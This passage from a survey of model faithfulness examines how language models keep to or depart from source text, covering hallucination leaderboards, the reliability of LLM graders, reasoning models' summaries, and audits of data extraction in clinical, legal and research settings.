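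Δ = logit(w | with the added text) − logit(w | without it).

After the false sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich", a small model's score for "Munich" rises sharply. Across such false sentences, the average increase in the false answer's score fell from 9.69 in the smallest Cerebras model (111 million parameters) to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). An increase of 9.69 multiplies a word's odds against an unaffected word by about 16,000, and an increase of 2.30 multiplies them by about ten. When the added text was a random word such as "Calculator", the increase in that word's score grew with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia showed the same two trends.

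Kukreja and colleagues describe the first trend as growing resistance to misinformation. For a user who wants the model to follow the document, the same trend is a growing tendency to override it. This is consistent with Longpre and colleagues' finding that memorisation rose with model size. However, these models had not been trained to follow instructions, and instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiment.

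### Compressing text with larger models

*When Less is More* (2026) studies trained compressors on a task whose only aim is to keep to the source. These compressors work very differently from a model prompted with a document. A compressor turns each 256-token piece of text into a few lists of numbers, called memory embeddings. A second model, the decoder, has to rebuild the text from those numbers without seeing the original. Developers use this method to process long inputs with less computation.

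The researchers trained nine models, from 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, as compressors at three rates, for a total of 27 compressors. They used the same 8B Llama model as the decoder throughout the main experiment. They measured how closely the rebuilt text matched the original with BLEU, a standard score for overlapping runs of words. They also measured how well the rebuilt text supported answers to two kinds of question. One kind asked about facts the researchers had deliberately made false, to see whether the rebuilt text kept them. The other asked about details such as who did what to whom. The table gives the results for the mildest compression, which leaves 64 embeddings for each 256 tokens.

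| Compressor | Text overlap (BLEU) | Accuracy on altered facts | Accuracy on relations and details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.95 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.94 | 83% | 82% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 83% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 74% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.94 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.92 | 73% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.97 | 71% | 64% |

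The largest compressor in each family had the best overlap score and the worst accuracy on both kinds of question. In one example, a large compressor replaced a blue-banded bee with a honey bee, the more familiar insect, and said that the flower shakes pollen onto the bee, when in fact the bee shakes the pollen loose. Such changes barely affect a score based on overlapping words.

The study found that compressors of around 3 or 4 billion parameters were more dependable than smaller or larger ones. At the most severe compression rate, with four embeddings per piece, accuracy on altered facts was 53% for Llama 1B, 62% for 3B and 53% for 90B.

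The study's failure rates shouldn't be read as typical, because the researchers discarded questions that all five Qwen3 compressors handled well. The models also differed in more than size. Qwen3's drop comes at 32B, the only version that Qwen Team didn't distill. Llama's comes at 11B, where the researchers switched to models built for both images and text and removed the image component. All the compressors used the same learning rate, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

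These differences explain some of the other results less easily. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, a model scored 33 out of 100 with the original text. With text rebuilt from the five Qwen3 compressors, from smallest to largest, it scored 24, 23, 21, 17 and 15. The decline was already clear by 8B, and Qwen Team had distilled all the models up to that size. A weak decoder doesn't seem to be the cause either. At the middle compression rate, the 32B compressor with a 32B decoder got 74% on one set of altered facts, while a 4B compressor with a 4B decoder got 81%.

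The study offers an explanation for each kind of error. The first is that larger compressors spread their memory over more directions, so common facts can compete with the unusual ones in the source. It measures the spread by effective rank,

erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total weight on direction i. If k directions carry equal weight, the effective rank is k. It rose from 857 for Qwen3 0.6B to 1,169 for 32B. Removing the weakest part of the 8B compressor's memory raised its accuracy on altered facts from 89% to 91%, still below the 94% of the 4B compressor, and removing more made it much worse. The spread therefore seems to explain only a small part of the problem.

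The second explanation is that a larger compressor's memory leaves the decoder less certain of the next word, so a fluent sentence with the roles reversed remains a plausible reconstruction. The researchers measured this uncertainty as entropy, −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every possible next token v. Errors about relations were more common when entropy was higher, but the researchers didn't show that higher entropy caused them.

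None of this applies directly to a large model with the whole document in its prompt, because it can still read the original words. It matters for products that compress documents before the model reads them, where the user may not know that the model never received the exact text.

### Which claims about size hold up

Larger models are generally better at answering when the document contains the answer. On PFaithBench, with reasoning off, this held in every model family with several sizes, although the gains levelled off among the largest models in some families.

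Model size has no comparably consistent effect on invented answers. On PFaithBench, Llama 3.1 70B over-answered 29% of the time, compared with 49% for the 8B version. Roig found the reverse, and Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no effect of size on abstention between 8B and 405B. These tests used the same Llama models, so differences in training can't explain the conflicting results. Differences between the tests probably matter more. PFaithBench removes one fact from a short context, whereas Roig asked about missing facts across many similar documents.

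Several kinds of experiments, including those with T5, the models without post-training and the compressors, support the claim that larger models more often replace facts in their context with memorized ones. Llama 3.1 8B's improvement suggests that instructions and training can outweigh this tendency.

We don't know how far these findings apply to the leading proprietary models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish parameter counts and the largest model in PFaithBench has only 70 billion parameters. Price is a poor substitute for size, since a company may also train its cheaper models differently. Outsiders could still test the effect of reasoning by giving the paired questions to one proprietary model at several reasoning settings.

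## Graded summaries and long answers

Most of the tests described so far ask for a short answer that a program can compare with an answer key. A summary has no answer key because many summaries can be faithful to the same document, so researchers check what the model wrote against the source. Another model usually does this checking and, like the LLM judges in the first section, it can misread the source.

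### Splitting a text into claims

A common method is to divide the text into claims that each state one fact, then label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Suppose a model summarises the Mill Lane inspection record from the first section like this: "Osei inspected the bridge in March, replaced two cracked bolts on the south railing and found no other damage."

| Claim | Label | Reason |
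|---|---|---|
| Osei inspected the bridge in March | Supported | The record gives 14 March |
| Two bolts were cracked | Supported | The record mentions two |
| The bolts were on the south railing | Contradicted | The record has the north railing |
| Osei replaced the bolts | Unsupported | The record doesn't name who replaced them |
| Osei found no other damage | Unsupported | The record lists none but doesn't rule it out |

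The last two labels are debatable. Many readers would infer both claims from the record, so careful annotators could count from one to three errors in this sentence.

Most leaderboards count a summary as a failure if it contains any error, which magnifies the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims will fail about a third of error-free 20-claim summaries (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

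That may be one reason why splitting doesn't always help. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared graders on four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries a grader catches and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o averaged 77% when it judged whole summaries with its best prompt and 73% when it judged lists of claims, although the prompts also differed in other ways.

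### Vectara's leaderboard

The software company Vectara has published a widely used leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023. Its grader, HHEM, is a small model trained only to detect hallucinations. It scores each summary against its article from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

The original test had about 1,000 articles from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. Half had about 217 words or fewer and a quarter had 42 or fewer, so there was often little to get wrong. By early 2025, GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 1.5%, and the leading models' scores were so close that the leaderboard barely distinguished them.

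In late 2025, Vectara replaced the articles with more than 7,700 others, up to 32K tokens long, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, including a passage from a technical manual about which pins control how a device starts. In the prompt, Vectara tells models to use only the passage and not to infer anything or use their own knowledge.

Rates were much higher on the new articles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while the far more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These companies have since released newer models, so the figures only describe models from late 2025. Nor can we measure how much models have changed by comparing these results with the earlier leaderboard, because both the articles and the grader changed. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still used HHEM-2.1 in August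 2025, but the new test uses the company's commercial version.

The rates exclude articles that a model declines to summarise, but Vectara ranked only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

Vectara also found that rates generally rose with the length of the article. But the prompt allows a summary to be up to 20% as long as its source, or 100 words for a 500-word article and 2,000 for a 10,000-word one. If a model got 0.5% of its claims wrong regardless of length, about 5% of summaries with 10 claims would contain at least one error, compared with 39% of those with 100 claims. Rates could therefore rise with length even if models were as accurate per claim on long articles as on short ones.

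One score per summary also can't show whether errors are more common towards the end of a long summary. To find that out, annotators have to mark the exact words that are wrong.

### FaithBench, RAGTruth and FaithJudge

FaithBench, which researchers at Vectara and several universities built, contains 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators marked the unsupported words in the summaries and sorted them into three groups. "Unwanted" hallucinations contradict the article or lack any support, "benign" ones are not in the article but agree with general knowledge, and "questionable" ones are hard to classify.

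Tamber and colleagues report that 396 of the 750 summaries (53%) had an unwanted hallucination and only 203 had none of any kind. These rates are far above normal because the researchers chose articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed. FaithBench is useful for testing graders on hard cases, but not for estimating how often an ordinary summary will be wrong.

Besides summaries, RAGTruth has answers to questions, based on supplied passages, and descriptions of businesses, based on structured Yelp data. The responses come from six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The human labels miss some errors, as the first section described.

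FaithJudge, the grader that Tamber and colleagues developed, uses both sets of annotations. Its prompt for grading a new response includes other models' responses to the same source, along with the errors people found in them. If two earlier summaries of the bridge record had put the bolts on the wrong railing, for example, FaithJudge would have those errors as examples when checking the railing in the next summary.

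These examples raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on FaithBench from 69% to 84%. With them, it caught 322 of the 396 summaries that had unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 that had none. It flagged only 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst problem was a benign addition.

The method works only for sources that people have already annotated. The examples also show the mistakes of ten older models, and Tamber and colleagues measured the 84% on summaries by those same models. If newer models make different mistakes, the examples may help less.

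### How well graders agree with people

The table shows the balanced accuracy of four graders that judged whole summaries without annotated examples. AlignScore is another small model trained to compare a text with its source. AggreFact contains summaries by models that predate ChatGPT, and TofuEval contains summaries of meetings.

| Grader | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval | FaithBench |
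|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 73% | 53% | 57% | 50% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 77% | 64% | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 83% | 76% | 66% |
| o3-mini | 82% | 80% | 69% | 69% |

HHEM's result on FaithBench is unfairly low, because HHEM was one of the detectors whose disagreements determined which articles the benchmark included. But it also scored only 64% on RAGTruth's summaries, even though its training data included other parts of RAGTruth. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom had worked at Vectara, acknowledge these weaknesses in the company's grader.

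Human labels are also imperfect. FaithBench's annotators often disagreed about benign and questionable cases, and Tamber and colleagues noticed some mistaken labels. Some of a grader's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the human labels.

A grader's accuracy has a predictable effect on the rates it produces. Let p be the true share of faulty summaries, s the share of faulty ones that the grader catches, and c the share of sound ones that it passes. The published rate is then

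s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p).

The difference between two models' published rates is the true difference multiplied by s + c − 1. This factor was about 0.68 for FaithJudge on FaithBench, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 7. For HHEM, whose balanced accuracy averaged 66% over the four collections, the same gap would appear as about 3.

The formula also limits what a low rate can show. HHEM gave GPT-4o a rate of 1.5%, so it can't have rejected many sound summaries, but it could have missed a large share of the faulty ones.

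All this assumes that a grader is equally accurate on both models, but an LLM judge might favour its own writing. FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind's leaderboard for responses based on long documents, tries to prevent this by combining judges from three companies (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

Tamber and colleagues tested for favouritism by having three models grade their own and each other's responses with the FaithJudge method. The table gives the share of 511 responses that each judge labelled hallucinated.

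| Responses written by | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

No judge put its own responses first, so favouritism doesn't seem to be a large problem here. The judges differ much more in how strict they are. Their scores for the same o3-mini responses ranged from 5.7% to 18.4%, even though all three had the same annotated examples. The order of the models hardly changed from judge to judge, which suggests such tests are better at ranking models than at estimating how often a model is wrong.

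Combining judges can cancel out mistakes they make separately, but doesn't help if they all miss the same error. A majority vote of these three judges reached 88% balanced accuracy on RAGTruth's summaries, compared with 85% for o3-mini alone. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the vote did slightly worse than o3-mini.

### One model with rates from 1.4% to 40%

Several of these tests have used GPT-4o, though it is now an old model. The HHEM and FACTS rates below come from Vectara's early 2025 comparison, *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*. The FaithJudge rates come from Tamber and colleagues.

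| Source documents | Grader | GPT-4o's hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's original articles | Pairs of FACTS judges | 1.4% to 1.9% |
| Vectara's original articles | HHEM-2.1 | 1.5% |
| RAGTruth questions and passages | FaithJudge | 5% |
| RAGTruth articles | FaithJudge | 10% |
| RAGTruth business data | FaithJudge | 20% |
| FaithBench articles | FaithJudge | 40% |

The same grader produced all four FaithJudge rates, so the differences between them come from the documents and tasks. The rates are probably higher than a typical user would see, because FaithBench's articles are unusually hard and Tamber and colleagues kept only the RAGTruth sources on which at least one of the six original models had made an error.

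The gap between models can also depend on the task. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o were close on RAGTruth's articles, with 19 and 15 faulty summaries out of 150. On the business data, the Llama model had 77 faulty descriptions out of 150 and GPT-4o had 30. A company that wants descriptions written from database records would learn little from a leaderboard that ranks models on news summaries.

Changing from HHEM to the FACTS judges barely affected the measured hallucination rate for GPT-4o but greatly lowered it for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. On the same original articles, Vectara measured a rate for DeepSeek-R1 of 14.3% with HHEM and between 3.1% and 4.4% with pairs of FACTS judges.

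### Do reasoning models write less faithful summaries?

R1's high score was one of several that made reasoning models look worse at summarising. In Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, the reasoning model did worse than a comparable ordinary model in all four pairs, according to HHEM:

| Ordinary model | Rate | Reasoning model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
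| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |

The last two gaps are about nine and five summaries out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The FACTS judges instead scored o1 slightly higher than GPT-4o.

Vectara then tested whether the reasoning itself caused R1's errors. It put R1's written reasoning into V3's prompt and asked V3 to write the summary from it. V3's error rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. Telling V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%. So the reasoning text didn't increase V3's errors, but the experiment can't rule out that the training that taught R1 to reason changed how R1 writes, because V3 never had that training.

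R1 added some details that were not in the articles but are true or very likely true. Where an article mentioned a "grow house" and plants, R1 wrote that the police had found cannabis. It also called *Rio* an "animated" film and *Weekly Idol* a "South Korean" show.

Five annotators read 50 pairs of summaries in which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. The hallucinations were benign in 33 of R1's summaries and 7 of V3's, which leaves 13 serious cases for R1 and 12 for V3. Nearly all of R1's excess in this sample therefore came from true additions. However, the sample isn't random, because HHEM's verdicts determined which pairs were included.

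That explains much of the disagreement between the graders. HHEM penalised R1's true additions, while ordinary LLM judges mostly did not, perhaps because they had learned the same facts. A judge given a standard prompt agreed with the annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries. Telling the judge to go through the summary sentence by sentence raised agreement to 78%.

Vectara, which sells HHEM, argues that these results favour its product because HHEM agreed with the annotators on 88% of R1's summaries. But a grader that flagged every R1 summary would have agreed on 92%. HHEM agreed on only 70% of V3's summaries. If both percentages refer to the same 50 pairs, HHEM must have passed at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries in which people found a hallucination. V3's rate of 3.9% may therefore be too low, and the true gap between the two models may be smaller than reported.

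Reasoning models do much better under FaithJudge, which usually lets benign additions pass. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the three lowest rates were from reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.7% and a later release of R1 at 9.8%. GPT-4o's rate was 15.9%. These models differ in far more than reasoning, but the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that reasoning makes summaries less faithful.

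The high error rates of reasoning models on Vectara's newer articles may also include many true additions, which count as errors because the prompt forbids them. A buyer would want to know how many of GPT-5's errors were true additions like "South Korean" and how many would mislead a reader, but the published rates don't separate the two.

Two other studies add to the uncertainty about GPT-5. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) found GPT-5 to be the most faithful option tested, according to the automatic measures SummaC and AlignScore. AlignScore is a poor basis for this finding because its larger version did little better than guessing on summaries by modern models. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) gave GPT-5 a faithfulness score of 96.4% and found no meaningful improvement over GPT-4o.

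The 2026 study also compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same models. Qwen3-235B scored 95.3% for faithfulness without reasoning and 93.9% with it, while GLM-4.6 scored 95.5% both ways. These differences are much smaller than the gap between R1 and V3 under HHEM.

### Longer or more detailed output

A model that writes longer summaries has more chances to make a mistake, so length could explain some of the difference between reasoning models and others. This explanation doesn't fit the conversation study well, because reasoning models there were more concise than ordinary models of similar size but no more faithful. They also included more of the important content.

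Extra detail is a more plausible explanation than extra length. R1's additions in the published examples are single words that make a sentence more specific and would hardly change the word count. A model that tries to cover more of a conversation has to state more details, and each one can be wrong. To test this, researchers would need to compare errors per claim in summaries of equal length and count true additions separately from false ones.

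Asking for a shorter summary may therefore do little to stop such additions. They matter most when someone relies on the summary in place of a record. The article about the grow house reported only that the police had found "plants", but a lawyer who read R1's summary would think the article had identified them as cannabis.

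## Human audits of data extraction and deployed products

Hospitals, companies and researchers now use language models to extract data from source texts into forms. When the source doesn't give a detail, a model can leave it out of a summary, but a form still has a field for it, and the model may put something there. People have checked many of these extractions field by field.

### Why models fill fields that should be empty

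The user first writes a schema, which lists each field with its value type and a short description. A schema for the Mill Lane inspection record might have a number for the load limit, a date for the next inspection and an amount for the repair cost.

The record gives no repair cost. If the schema requires a number in that field, the model has no valid way to report that the cost is missing. Many providers also offer constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the schema. Under this constraint, the model would have to enter a number.

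Even a schema that permits empty fields can encourage a model to guess, because naming a field implies that the document has a value for it. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, calls this "completion pressure". A review of extraction tools, *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, describes models that made up the number of participants in a study. Models trained further on randomised trials also invented details typical of such trials when the paper described another kind of study.

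Categories can cause the same problem. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that classifies papers on quality control. The researchers asked the papers' authors to rate its output. One field recorded whether a method belonged to Phase I or Phase II of process monitoring, and the tool assigned a phase even to methods that don't divide this way. The researchers later added a "not applicable" option. Without it, a more capable model might not have helped, because the form had no suitable answer.

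### Three states of a field

The table applies the three states that Ferguson and colleagues distinguish (filled, explicitly empty and missing) to an invented output for the bridge record.

| Field | Correct entry | Model's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | R. Osei | R. Osei | Correct |
| Load limit | 12 tonnes | 20 tonnes | Wrong value |
| Next inspection | September | Field missing | Omission |
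| Bolts replaced | 2 | Explicitly empty | Value wrongly reported as absent |
| Repair cost | Explicitly empty | £340 | Invented value |
| Contractor | Explicitly empty | Explicitly empty | Correct |

An explicitly empty field indicates that the record gives no value, which a person can check. A missing field is ambiguous because, as *HUGO-CS* (2026) points out, the source may have had nothing to report or the model may have overlooked the information.

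Few studies publish separate rates for wrong, omitted and invented values. Ferguson and colleagues define the categories but don't report how often each occurred.

### Long forms and long documents

Ferguson and colleagues tested six leading models from late 2025, which got only 4.6% of the fields right. On the seven financial filings, whose schema has 369 fields, the models got none right. These scores reflect formatting more than reading, because an output with invalid formatting scored zero on every field and the filings made up 84% of all the fields. Of the 42 attempts at a filing, 20 failed because of a stray comma, which a simple program could have removed, and 19 returned nothing usable. When the output was valid, 73% of the fields passed, although the valid outputs came mostly from easier documents.

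The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% when the researchers switched on the providers' versions of constrained decoding, which should prevent stray commas. Part of the drop came from schemas that the providers rejected. GPT-5's score on credit agreements also fell, from 87% to 70%.

Models seem to make far fewer errors on shorter forms. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* describes a test in which a model extracted 14 values from each of 40 synthetic letters. The model was 99.8% accurate when it extracted one value at a time and 99.5% accurate when it extracted all 14 together, a difference of fewer than two values per 560. A human annotator scored 98%.

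To study longer documents, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) at the software company LlamaIndex built a separate benchmark, also called ExtractBench, with 370 business documents. The table shows F1 scores by document length for five of the 14 systems, with precision (the share of returned values that were right) and recall (the share of expected values that the system got right) for the longest documents.

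| System | Up to 10 pages | 11 to 50 pages | Over 50 pages | Precision, over 50 | Recall, over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88% | 70% | 28% | 84% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77% | 76% | 36% | 71% | 34% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 96% | 91% | 79% | 94% | 79% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90% | 79% | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 97% | 93% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

Most of what Gemini returned from long documents was right, but it returned only a fraction of what was there. Models that answered in a single pass tended to stop before the end of a long list. Codex and Claude Code, which can write programs to work through a file, left out much less. Missing rows are easy to overlook because the rows that are present look fine.

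Only 20 of the documents had more than 50 pages. LlamaIndex sells LlamaExtract, the system that ranked first. For many of the real documents, the reference answers came partly from values that several extraction systems agreed on, so a mistake they all made could have been counted as correct. The researchers describe invented values in blank fields as the typical failure on dense forms, but they don't report how often this happens.

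More expensive models weren't reliably better. The three GPT models scored 75%, 85% and 89% in order of price, while the three Gemini models all scored between 78% and 80%. The three Claude models scored about 30% each, probably because rejected documents counted as zero. Opus 4.8 scored 87% when it ran in Claude Code.

### Clinical records

In clinical studies, the reference data can be nearly as unreliable as the model. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared a model's entries from radiation oncology notes with routinely collected data. On the test set, 83.8% matched and 8.6% gave a conflicting specific value. The remaining 7.6% were presumably blank in one of the two sources. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong, so a good part of the model's apparent error rate may come from errors in that data.

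Accuracy also depends on the type of field. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. It got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right but did worse on free text and categories. Most of its date and number errors were omissions or values that didn't fit the form. The human extractor made different mistakes, such as reading the three dimensions of a nodule correctly but not entering them in three separate fields.

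Results were much worse for the bowel disease charts in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, where accuracy was 69.3% for MedGemma 3 and 59.4% for Llama 3.3. Neither model returned anything for three variables that had values in the reference data. Two of these required clinical judgement, and the third, family history of cancer, may be scattered across several notes. More than a third of the values that MedGemma did return were also incorrect.

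*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested models on compiling medication lists from health records and found that they omitted medications more often than they invented them. Precision was higher than recall for every combination of model and data format.

Some studies report high accuracy with a weaker human check. For *Predicting Pediatric Urological Surgery Duration Through Multimodal Patient-Physician Feature Fusion*, one engineer scored four fields in 500 records, and the averages ranged from 93.4% to 99.6%. A fabricated value scored zero and an incomplete one got partial credit, so the averages don't show how common each kind of error was. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* reports over 90% accuracy on notes from more than 6,000 patients, but its reviewers checked the model's output instead of extracting the values independently. A reviewer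 who sees a plausible value first may accept it too easily, and may not search the notes for values the model left blank.

### Research papers

Researchers who combine studies in a meta-analysis have to copy numbers out of each paper. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 90 papers about intercropping, or growing two crops together. The models had to fill in 42 fields for each experimental comparison, and the researchers compared the results with data experts had collected by hand.

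Their overall score combines three measures:

E = 2SFC / (SF + C),

where S is how closely the values agree when both datasets have one, F is the share of the model's filled fields that are also filled in the experts' data, and C is the share of the experts' filled fields that the model filled. A model with S = 0.8, F = 0.9 and C = 0.6 would score about 0.65. The best average score was 0.577, but the researchers don't publish the three parts separately. The score could therefore reflect mainly wrong values, mainly omissions or a mixture.

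The measure of invented values is also indirect, because it counts a value as unsupported if the experts left the field empty, even if the paper contains it. The experts calculated some values themselves, so a model that copied only what the paper stated could lose marks for omitting them.

A wrong entry doesn't have to be invented. The main outcome in these papers is the land-equivalent ratio,

LER = (yield of crop 1 mixed / yield alone) + (yield of crop 2 mixed / yield alone).

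Suppose barley yields 300 grams per square metre in the mixture and 400 alone, and peas yield 200 in the mixture and 400 alone. The ratio is 300/400 + 200/400 = 1.25. If a model swaps the two barley yields, the ratio becomes 1.83, even though every yield comes from the paper.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the original meta-analysis with the extracted data. The experts' data showed that crops with less overlap in their growing seasons used land more efficiently, with a slope of 0.290. When each model extracted the data with a single prompt, all six datasets gave a positive slope, but most of the slopes were too steep. Five were statistically significant. The sixth, 0.295, was the closest to the experts' slope but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Splitting the work between several agents didn't reliably help. In a sample of eight papers, the multi-agent system produced 15 records for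 a paper that had two and none for two others.

Experts also disagree about what a paper reports. For *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics*, Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) had 13 specialists extract data on solar cells, and all of them agreed in only 13% of cases. The researchers resolved the disagreements to create a reference set of 101 cells from 20 papers. More than 90% of the values from the best models matched it. The researchers chose precision over completeness, which suits a large database better than a review that needs every result.

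When language models extract data for medical reviews, they seem to leave out details more often than they invent them. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3 on orthopaedic papers and found that most faults were missing details, such as the range for an average. In more serious errors, the models assigned a surgical technique to the wrong operation, such as the first surgery instead of the revision. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found an error rate of 5.2%.

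These rates may not apply to other projects. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* notes that most earlier evaluations used one model, a small dataset or a single run, and that several had models assess their own output.

### Regulatory documents

Megahed and colleagues got some of the best results in this literature with two small, cheap models. Four reviewers checked the manufacturer, vehicle models and model years extracted from 30 car recall notices, and they marked the field fully correct in 98.6% of their 720 ratings. Those ratings cover only 180 extracted fields, since all four reviewers rated each one. Recall notices nearly always contain these three facts, so the language models had little opportunity to invent anything.

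One notice did leave out the truck models, naming only two brands and referring readers elsewhere for the list. GPT-5.4 Nano left the models field empty, and three of the four reviewers marked this as incorrect. The empty field was defensible, because the notice gave only brands. Human reviewers can therefore penalise a language model for correctly declining to fill a field.

Scores were lower on documents that require more interpretation. *RegExtract* (Circi, Lionti and colleagues, 2026) used 20 documents on US state rules for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Two experts annotated 488 fields, such as which products a rule covers and who must comply. With the best prompt, GPT-4o averaged 0.74 on the details of each rule. Some fields earned partial credit and the averages left out documents with invalid output, so this score isn't an accuracy rate.

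### News, clinical and legal products

Many products search for sources before answering. A wrong answer may come from misusing a source the product found or from failing to find the right one. A better search engine could fix only the second problem.

Asgari and colleagues audited clinical notes that a model wrote from the full transcript of each consultation, without any search. The unsupported sentences and omissions in those notes were therefore all failures to use the transcript the model had been given. According to *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, repeated changes to the prompt brought error rates below the human baseline, but omissions remained a problem.

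The two causes are hard to separate in the news audit. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists at 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 45% of the answers had significant issues and 31% had sourcing problems. At least 14% therefore had a significant issue that didn't involve sourcing.

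A sourcing problem could mean that an assistant misused a source or that it failed to find the right one. An assistant that credits the BBC with a claim the BBC's article doesn't make has misused a source. If it relies on an outdated page, it may have reported that page accurately but failed to find a newer one. To tell these problems apart, auditors would need to see the pages each assistant retrieved and check whether they contained the answer, much as Joren and colleagues did when they sorted contexts into sufficient and insufficient.

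*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) audited legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, asked the tools more than 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it, and they found both kinds. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions.

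In one case, a Thomson Reuters tool cited the federal bankruptcy rules for a statement they don't contain. In another, the LexisNexis tool presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022. Older judgments set out that test, so the tool could have accurately reported what it retrieved and still misstated current law. Both companies have since changed their products, so the rates describe the tools as they were in 2024.

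### Totals that must add up

Some documents contain sums and repeated totals that make it possible to check an extraction without reference answers. Aggarwal, Narang and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract seven volumes of accounts from the Indian state of Karnataka, over 1,000 pages in all. A program then checked whether individual items added up to the extracted totals, and whether totals that appeared in two places matched. About 80% of the sums and 96% of the repeated totals passed.

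These aren't accuracy rates, because one wrong figure can make a sum of many correct figures fail. The main benefit is that a person knows where to look when a sum fails. On page 3 of the first volume, for example, only two of the four columns under one heading added up.

When a model invents an amount, the extracted amounts usually no longer add up to the printed total, but some errors leave the sum unchanged. Suppose a repair bill lists £200 for steel and £140 for paint, with a total of £340. The amounts still add up to £340 if a model swaps them, or if it misreads one and adjusts the other to fit the total. Checking the sum also can't catch errors in names, dates or descriptions.

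Shabih and colleagues similarly use the laws of physics, rejecting solar cells whose reported performance exceeds the theoretical maximum. This removes impossible values but doesn't catch invented values that are plausible.

### Required quotations

A user can also require the model to quote the passage that supports each value, then have a program search the document for the quotation. If the model invented a repair cost of £340, the document would contain no sentence to support it.

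Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, apply this idea to legal citations in about 330,000 Italian tax judgments. After a model extracts the citations, separate software looks for each one in the original judgment and deletes any it can't find. The filter won't catch a real citation attached to the wrong legal issue, and it may delete a correct one if the software doesn't recognise how the judge wrote it.

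A genuine quotation also doesn't prove the value beside it is right. The swapped barley yields would pass a check for genuine quotations, because both numbers are in the paper's table. Circi and colleagues found that asking about documents and individual rules in separate prompts left the accuracy of the values unchanged but lowered the scores for the supporting passages, so some correct values may have come with the wrong evidence.

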